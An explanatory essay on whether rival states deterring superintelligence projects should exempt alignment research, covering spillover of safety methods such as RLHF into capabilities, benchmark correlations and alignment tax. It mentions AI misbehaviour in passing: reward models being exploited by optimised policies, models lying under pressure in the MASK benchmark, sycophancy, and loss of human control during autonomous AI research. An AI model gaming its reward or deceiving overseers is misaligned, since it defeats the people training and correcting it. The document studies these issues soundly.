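# Capability gains from past alignment research as a reason for rival states to refuse a safety exemption

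## What a safety exemption under AI deterrence would protect

A safety exemption is a rule under which rival states agree not to sabotage or punish work that its sponsor declares to be alignment or safety research. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The idea of an exemption belongs to a debate about how great powers might keep each other from racing to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Some strategists expect states to threaten sabotage against each other's most dangerous AI projects. One reason to exempt safety work from that threat is that a superintelligence its makers could not control would endanger every country. But some methods that researchers developed for safety also made AI systems more useful and more profitable. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human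 feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that people prefer. An analyst advising a government on whether to honour an exemption has to decide how much weight to give that history.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the sabotage threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta. The paper describes a regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine.

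They expect sabotage because a rival loses whichever way the leader's project turns out. If the leading state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, it may gain weapons that overwhelm everyone else and perhaps even cancel a nuclear deterrent. If it loses control, the resulting catastrophe will also harm other countries. Promises don't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. They also think sabotage is feasible now, because frontier AI depends on huge, hot data centres that are hard to bury, on laboratories with lax security and on a fragile supply chain for chips.

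Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres and finally broader hostilities that threaten assets unconnected with AI. At each step, the state under pressure can back down, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure is enough.

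Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a maiming attack, as the MAIM literature calls it, comes before the harm and is based on a rival's judgment about what a project will become. Whether a project is attacked therefore depends heavily on how the rival classifies it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors. Companies already use AI to help human researchers, but that does not count. In a recursion, something like thousands of AI systems would do all of the research themselves. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, which is a tolerable lag at ordinary speeds. If research runs at machine speed, the same few months could separate a state that has superintelligence from one that does not. Humans would also have little oversight during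 a recursion, so it could plausibly lead to loss of control as well as to dominance.

### What the proposal leaves alone

In describing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish destabilizing AI projects, which rivals consider threatening enough to justify sabotage, from acceptable use. Their main example of acceptable use is running consumer services. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains no exemption for alignment research.

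If anything, their comments on alignment point the other way. In answer to a question about "solving the alignment problem", they treat control of a recursion as something to manage continuously, with no final solution. They call a project to carry out a recursion "currently ill-advised", partly because people could not keep up and the AI systems would have to research their own safeguards. At the end of the paper they do allow for a recursion, but a slow one supervised by several states. Some of the most important safety research they discuss would therefore take place within the activity they want states to deter or run jointly.

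A safety exemption would be an addition to MAIM as Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed it, though they do not name alignment research as a target either. A small team studying the behaviour of an existing chatbot would hardly count as a destabilizing project on any reading, so it would need no exemption. The exemption would matter only for work that could otherwise draw sabotage, such as very large training runs in the name of alignment or AI systems doing safety research with little human involvement. A rival would also find these programmes the hardest to trust.

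This kind of exemption sorts research by its declared purpose, while other proposals sort it by effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a pact led by the United States and China that would prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. It would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A training method that its inventors sincerely built for safety would pass a test of purpose but fail a test of effect if it also advanced frontier capabilities.

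### The quarrel over red lines

A red line is a threshold that triggers a response when crossed. Critics of MAIM say it has no workable red line, and a safety exemption would have the same problem, because nobody can define protected work without some idea of where forbidden work begins.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence factor by factor. They point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of them dramatic enough to justify an attack. They call this the "salami slicing problem". They also doubt that a rival could see the relevant work or that its threats would be credible, since a state whose data centres were attacked might retaliate with something much worse.

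David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. He sets three conditions for a red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, rivals must be able to monitor it, and the parties must be able to communicate it clearly. He thinks recursion makes a poor red line because it is so close to things everyone would tolerate, such as AI that writes software on its own. By the time a rival notices the difference, it may be too late. He also finds the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* circular, because it relies on the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, yet a rival without inspectors may not know when to carry out the threat. He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at large concentrations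 of computing power.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied in September 2025. They say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold lies. Courts routinely apply imprecise terms like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless, but they expect talks between states, and if necessary the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, to resolve the remaining ambiguity.

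This is a fairly persuasive defence of vague threats, but a much weaker defence of a vague exemption, because an exemption is an assurance. A government that is unsure exactly where the line is will tend to keep well back from it, which is what the threatening state wants. Laboratories may also hold back if they don't know whether their safety work is protected, or they may continue it in secret. Vagueness therefore weakens an exemption, which exists to prevent both outcomes.

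A precise list of exempt methods would be easy for inspectors to check, but it would become outdated as people found new uses for the methods on it. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines for autonomous research, which involve the same trade-off. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", while another complained that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it.

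### What governments have done so far

No government appears to have proposed or refused a safety exemption, so the question is about future decisions. MAIM is a proposal, and partly a prediction, by people outside government. Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is never quite made clear which of the two it is.

The United States and China have a channel in which the matter could come up. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). They also agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classes these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they are voluntary and lack enforcement or verification. In November, US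 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though no written statement from their talks records this.

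None of this is a promise about anyone's research, and the United States has not even settled on a threat that an exemption could limit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends a national AI deterrence strategy to fill what it describes as a significant gap. That strategy would protect American systems from theft and sabotage, and does not cover threats against foreign projects.

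### Alignment, capabilities and the stages of training

Some alignment research changes how models behave, and some only examines them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes checking both whether a model's outputs appear benign and whether the model reaches them "for the right reason", which means studying the computation inside it. Capabilities are what an AI system can do across tasks, whatever aims it serves.

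Alignment research is defined by its purpose and capabilities by results, so one piece of work can fall under both definitions without anyone being dishonest. Spillover is the usual term for a gain in capabilities, usefulness or investment that results from work done for safety.

How spillover happens depends on which stage of a model's development the safety work enters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gives the model a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some reasoning. After pretraining, it is good at continuing a document but does not consistently respond to a question by answering it.

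Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. It usually needs far less computing power than pretraining, but it can still change the model's behaviour greatly because it teaches the model which of its learned patterns to use.

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system on scores instead of example answers. The system attempts a task, a test or a judge rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better-rated behaviour more likely. The score might record whether code runs. In RLHF, it comes from a second model that imitates human preferences. The procedure is the same for safety and commercial uses, which differ in what earns a high score.

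Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of post-training, and many of the alignment methods in commercial use belong to this stage. MIRI notes that capabilities can grow considerably after pretraining, in ways that even the developers do not fully foresee. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that rivals could sabotage a large pretraining run relatively easily, but might get no early warning of a dangerous advance that took only a little post-training on an existing model. Their point applies best to lighter methods, since reinforcement learning at the frontier can itself use a great deal of computing power. Even so, an exemption for alignment research would cover a lot of work at the stage that outsiders see least well.

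### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The argument for refusing a safety exemption is that alignment research has advanced capabilities before, so rival states should not exempt it now. People can mean two rather different things by this.

The strong form of the claim is that a rival should treat every declared alignment programme as capability development, so a large safety programme would be as much a reason for sabotage as a commercial one of the same size. One famous case of alignment research spilling over into capabilities cannot establish this. Defenders of the claim have to show either that such spillover is the normal result of alignment research or that outsiders cannot tell the harmless programmes from the rest. Safety methods that added little to capabilities would be strong evidence against the claim, provided that a rival could recognise such methods from outside.

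The weak form is that a rival should not exempt a programme automatically just because its sponsor declares it to be safety work. The rival would first examine the programme, perhaps through inspections. This form needs much less evidence. It is enough that some sincere safety work has produced large capability gains and that a sponsor's description of its purpose did not reveal this in advance. The rival could still exempt a great many programmes. Refusing an automatic exemption also does not mean attacking a project, because under MAIM a rival would have reason to act only if the project looked destabilizing.

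A rival might also have a reason to refuse that does not depend on what past alignment research did. Under MAIM, other states have as much to fear from a superintelligence that its owner controls as from one that nobody controls. Alignment research that worked perfectly and added nothing to capabilities would still make a bid for dominance safer for the state attempting it. This argument could justify refusal even if RLHF had never existed, so an analyst should not count it as support for the argument from spillover. The spillover argument depends on what particular methods added to AI systems, and on how much sooner those gains arrived than they otherwise would have.

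## How to measure whether a safety method advanced capabilities

People who say that a safety method "advanced capabilities" may mean any of four effects, and a single method can have several of them. The method can improve a model's general abilities, so that it solves mathematics problems or writes programs that it could not manage before with any prompt. It can also make existing abilities easier to use. For example, training a pretrained model to answer questions adds little knowledge but makes the model far more useful. A safety method can bring in money and competition, because a reliable chatbot attracts customers, the customers attract investors, and other companies hurry to catch up. Finally, it can speed up AI research, for example by giving researchers a better coding assistant.

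A rival that fears an intelligence recursion should worry most about faster AI research, since it adds to every later advance. Higher general ability comes next, though mainly in frontier models, since a slight improvement in a small, old model's arithmetic is not a threat. Easier use matters less for the race, because the model's owner could probably have drawn the ability out by other means, such as careful prompting. It still matters somewhat, because a state is more dangerous when it can actually use its models for cyberattacks, and because a rival that has only seen a model in its harder-to-use form may underrate it.

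The money a safety method brings in is harder to account for. It may well be the largest effect in the long run, because it pays for chips and data centres. But the money spreads across a whole industry, often in both countries, and sabotaging the next alignment programme would not reverse its effect.

How much a rival should mind a capability gain also depends on whether it fears falling behind or losing control of AI. If researchers publish a method, both sides can use it, so both may reach superintelligence sooner while the gap between them stays the same. That outcome should concern only a government worried about losing control.

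### The capabilities externality

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offered a way to account for gains in general ability. (Hendrycks later proposed MAIM.) They imagine a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on a safety measure. Model B scores better on that measure but is otherwise no more capable. Model C scores better on the measure and also on general tasks, such as ordinary reasoning problems. They call model C's extra general ability a capabilities externality.

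They don't consider capability gains bad in themselves. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. Model B is therefore clearly safer than model A, while the case for model C needs further argument. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and they advise more cautious researchers to avoid general capability gains altogether. They reason that safety research should make systems safer than they would have become by default, and that many other people already work on capabilities.

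One recommended approach is to measure how much a method improves the safety goal, and then how much it improves something that correlates with general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model has seen before, is an example. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without much gain in accuracy.

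Hendrycks and Mazeika expected two popular safety goals to do badly on the second measurement. Training on people's preferences about summaries, answers and code can make a model generally more capable, because "users prefer smarter models". Work on truthfulness easily turns into work on accuracy, so they suggest aiming at honesty and calibration instead.

Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study the dangers of such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the capabilities. This advice is reasonable for a university group but less convincing for a frontier laboratory, which may be the first to build the system that its safety team wants to study.

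### A checklist that authors grade themselves

Hendrycks and Mazeika also drew up a 15-item questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for authors to complete about their own papers. Six items concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, then argue against themselves by naming a way in which it could hasten capabilities or catastrophe. The other four are boxes to tick:

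- The work advances tasks that usually belong to capabilities research.
- It helps with general goals, a long list that includes reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions.
- In humans, the skill goes along with general cognitive ability or education.
- The safety gain comes together with, or because of, other capability gains.

An earlier item on the sheet counts against methods that greatly reduce capabilities or economic utility, because developers under competitive pressure may drop them. A method therefore does best within a narrow range, where it neither reduces nor increases capabilities or economic utility by much.

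Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) attached a completed sheet to *Representation Engineering*, which describes how to read and alter the activity inside a language model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Under the item on balance, they wrote that the method nudges the behaviour of a fixed model, so it is "not improving general capabilities in any broad way". They left the last box, for safety that comes with capability gains, empty. Yet the paper's introduction reports an 18.1-point gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) later found in *Safetywashing* that TruthfulQA scores closely track general capability.

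Both claims could be true. If the model already held the right answers and the method brought them out, its general ability stayed the same and only became easier to use. But the sheet has no item for that distinction, and the completed version includes no measurement of general ability that would show whether this happened. A misunderstanding of the form can't explain the omission, because Hendrycks and Mazeika were both among the authors.

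Zou and colleagues, arguing against themselves, thought that progress against deceptive AI might make people less concerned about it, which could encourage developers or countries to race harder. That could happen even if the method didn't make any model more capable.

Self-grading would be a bigger problem under an exemption. An academic loses little by ticking a box, but a laboratory whose protection from sabotage depended on its answers would have a strong incentive to leave the boxes empty. The two measurements are more useful to outsiders because inspectors with access to the model could repeat them.

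### The Safetywashing method

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) make this easy.

They began with a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Their main results come from 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, which cover areas such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

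They then reduced each model's row to one number by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted mix of columns along which the rows differ most. If B is the rescaled table and PC1 (the first principal component) is the list of weights, the score of model i is

Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the table, so models good at one test were mostly good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B, among the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

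Finally, they ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 100% if both scores put the models in the same order and −100% if one order reverses the other. For comparison, the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A selection of their results:

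| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Converses well, as rated by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in research on supervision) | 77.7% |
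| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
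| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tracked capability closely. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers commonly use to show how well a model is aligned with human preferences. More capable models also knew more about ethics, but they were more sycophantic and behaved no more ethically in the games used to test this. Ren and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule about knowledge and behaviour from these results, because they found that plausible verbal arguments predicted the correlations poorly. For instance, two tests of robustness to adversarial inputs had correlations with capability of 81.5% and −28.4%.

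A state seeking an exemption could cite rising scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA as proof that its intent is protective. A rival should give that very little weight, since a larger model would probably have raised the scores just as much. A drop in sycophancy would be better evidence because, on the evidence here, sycophancy tends to get worse as models become more capable.

### Why correlation across models does not identify a cause

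Safetywashing measures how benchmark scores correlate across models, whereas the rival wants to know whether a particular method advanced capabilities. The 26 models differed in size, training data and developer. If bigger models do better at both mathematics and moral quizzes, the two scores will rise together even if no safety method contributed to either. The high correlation for ETHICS therefore can't show that research on machine ethics made any model more capable. Nor does a low correlation show that a method left capabilities unchanged. A new defence against jailbreaks might also improve reasoning, and the negative correlation across existing models wouldn't reveal it.

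Ren and colleagues' own results on calibration show the difference. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is based on the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The refinement term is very small when a model is highly accurate. Across language models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, so ranking models by Brier score is close to ranking them by accuracy. But when a researcher tries several calibration techniques on one model, its accuracy stays roughly constant, so differences in the score mostly reflect calibration.

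A laboratory can measure a safety method's effect on capabilities by training two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation, one with the method and one without, and giving both the same capability tests. If the copy trained with the method does consistently better, the method probably caused the gain. To separate new ability from easier use of existing ability, testers should also give the other copy plenty of help, such as worked examples in the prompt and several attempts at each problem. If the gap then closes, the method mainly made existing ability easier to use.

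Few outsiders could make this comparison at the frontier, because they would need the unreleased model and a great deal of computing power. It also misses effects on investment and research speed, which don't show up in a single model's test scores.

### Later tests of the benchmarks

Work published since 2024 mostly supports the finding that many safety benchmarks track capability, but it also gives reasons to distrust individual correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, although the relation to capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal tests did not fit this pattern, and models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended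 to refuse more harmless ones.

Some of this agreement comes from the format of the tests. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Format could explain part of the Safetywashing pattern, since that study used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and many capability tests are also multiple choice. Format can't explain the whole pattern, because MT-Bench uses open conversation and its scores still correlated closely with capability. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from the scores before comparing them, so we can't tell from their results how much distinct safety information would remain.

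Even a single benchmark can give opposite results. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with general capabilities of −37.3% for ambiguous questions and 76.8% for questions whose text supplies the answer. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model, but Desai and colleagues found that it correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

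Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and declining harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model samples from the same 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

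With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 39% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The high figures in the Safetywashing table are well above that, but the true correlations for CrowS-Pairs and human-written jailbreaks could be zero. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 26.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, but better designs are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy. Testers first pressure a model to lie about some point, then ask about the same point without pressure to establish what it believes. They count a lie if the first statement contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%) while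 honesty fell (−59.9%). More compute alone evidently doesn't raise the honesty score, so a rise would be fairly good evidence of real safety work, though it wouldn't show whether that work also improved capabilities.

### The alignment tax, and how it can be negative

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, the system loses all of its performance when it is aligned. The tax is negative if alignment makes the system more useful.

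A forum essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, recommends looking for methods of this last kind. It assumes that commercial pressure towards more capable AI is too strong to resist, so a safety method would spread most reliably if companies with no interest in safety had to adopt it to stay competitive. Its main example is RLHF, and another is process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which alignment training made small models less capable and large ones more capable.

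The essay also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should refrain from alignment research that might also advance capabilities. A strict version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice would therefore have little support in the field, and a rival can't assume that sincere safety researchers screen their work for capability gains.

Several readers objected to the idea of a negative tax. One argued that RLHF raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and expected that rewarding helpfulness alone would make the model even more capable. On this view, the harmlessness part carries a positive tax even though RLHF as a whole has a negative one. Another thought the proper comparison was with spending the same money directly on capabilities. A third pointed out that alignment work could improve capabilities on average while safe transformative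 AI remained harder to build than the dangerous kind.

A negative alignment tax is a form of spillover, so the essay recommends what a rival fears. Foreign governments will often be least willing to exempt the methods that companies most readily adopt. The objection about money, however, helps defenders of an exemption. If a laboratory would otherwise have spent its safety budget on ordinary capability research, the safety programme may have slowed the laboratory down overall, even if one of the programme's methods proved profitable.

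### Counterfactual acceleration

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier an advance came than it would have without the safety work. It depends on how much the method improved the model, which an analyst can express in months of ordinary progress, and on how much sooner the safety researchers found the method than others would have. A before-and-after test can show that a method improved a model by ten points, but not whether someone else would have found it a month later.

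Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Safety researchers discover a training method 12 months before anyone else would have, and the method accounts for a tenth of a year's progress in AI:

0.1 × 12 months = 1.2 months

For the next year, the frontier is about 1.2 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead then disappears, because other people would have had the method by that point anyway. The 12 months are how long the lead lasts, so it would be wrong to say that safety research brought AI forward by a year. The acceleration also can't be greater than the head start. If others were two weeks away from the same discovery, it brought AI forward by at most two weeks, however powerful the method was.

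Suppose the method also made AI researchers 5% faster during that year. They would make an extra 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months of progress, and they would keep it after everyone else had found the method, because the research would already be done. A rival should therefore worry more about faster research than about a one-off gain of the same size. Investment can also have a lasting effect, because it can leave behind data centres.

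A laboratory can estimate the size of a gain by training a model with and without the method. Nobody can rerun history without the safety researchers, so an analyst has to infer the head start they provided from evidence such as whether other groups were publishing similar ideas and had a commercial reason to pursue them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika made a small judgement of this kind in one of their sample checklists, for a project on the moral behaviour of game-playing agents. The project team had modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 would generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged that this contributed to capabilities research, but they left the box for general goals empty, partly because other tools already offered similar speedups. That seems fair for a minor software change. For a method that the whole industry adopted, reasonable analysts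 could estimate the head start at anything from a few months to several years, and their estimates of the acceleration could differ just as widely.

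## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it works and what it added

The AI industry adopted RLHF more widely than any other method that began as safety research. Researchers first tried it on video games and simulated robots, then on summaries, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants. In the papers from those five years, they openly explain why they wanted the method and report enough measurements to judge fairly well what it added.

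### From simulated robots to summaries

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for many tasks nobody knows how to define one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer could write a rough formula based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might satisfy it without doing what anybody wanted. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this difficulty to the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives. They wrote that being able to communicate our real objectives "would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

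The researchers replaced the formula with human judgement. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot or game-player then trained on the network's predictions. This required little human time, because people judged less than 1% of what the system did. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour.

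The safety motive appears to have been sincere, but Christiano and colleagues give another on the same page of the paper, where they say that doing without a hand-written score would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". A foreign reviewer who read the introduction in 2017 would have found the case for capabilities alongside the case for safety, but could not have learned from it how large the effect on commercial products would be. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they follow the same basic approach as preference-learning papers from 2012 and 2014, and they describe their main contribution as making it work with large neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

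Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues brought the method to language models at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They too gave a safety reason for the work, "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". A false statement in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous.

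"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. (Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.) Raters preferred this model's summaries to the ones people had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

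Some of that advantage came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between human feedback and imitation at the 6.7-billion-parameter size. The feedback also took thousands of hours of paid work, and the team could not afford an equivalent amount of high-quality examples for the imitating model. So the experiment doesn't show how much better human feedback is than spending the same money on good examples. Stiennon and colleagues did describe their methods as "generic techniques" for any task in which people can judge the results.

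### The algorithm

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. They belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and their stated aim was "aligning language models with user intent on a wide range of tasks". They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and trained it in three steps to produce InstructGPT.

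In the first, supervised step, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, the contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

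P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A scores one point more than B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1 / 1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 2 mean the same as scores of −4 and −5. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

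Training adjusts the reward model to give the contractors' choices as high a probability as possible. The model's error on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the contractor preferred. If it scored A one point above B and the contractor preferred A, the error is 0.31. If the contractor preferred B, the error is 1.31, and training changes the weights more.

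The third step is policy optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the system that chooses what to do, which here is the language model from the first step. This model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scores them without human involvement. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

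The score also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

Total reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training writes this answer, p_old is the probability that the earlier model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, the reward model gives an answer 2.0 points, the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to write it, and β is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the answer's final score is 1.7.

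Without such a restraint, a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers, so its scores for very different ones may be worthless. When Stiennon and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths, a little optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the computer player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

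### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the largest InstructGPT with several other versions of GPT-3, including one trained on FLAN and one on T0, which are collections of standard language tasks with written instructions compiled by other research groups. The last column below uses the preference formula to convert each percentage into a gap in reward.

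| Rival model (all with 175 billion parameters) | How often raters preferred InstructGPT | Equivalent reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that encourages it to follow instructions | 71% | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 after supervised examples only | 73% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79% | 1.3 |

The third row shows that the comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal beyond the supervised examples. The FLAN and T0 rows show an existing way to make a model follow instructions without relying on human preferences. On the customers' requests, it worked about as well as giving GPT-3 a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues think it fell short because the FLAN and T0 collections favour tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

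After reinforcement learning, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss, known as an alignment tax, by changing the training objective to also include predicting ordinary pretraining text, which helped the model retain what it had learned before. Scores then rose on all the tests and passed GPT-3's on HellaSwag, while raters liked the answers about as much as before. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation, so by the strictest definition of a capability gain, the result on these tests was a small loss.

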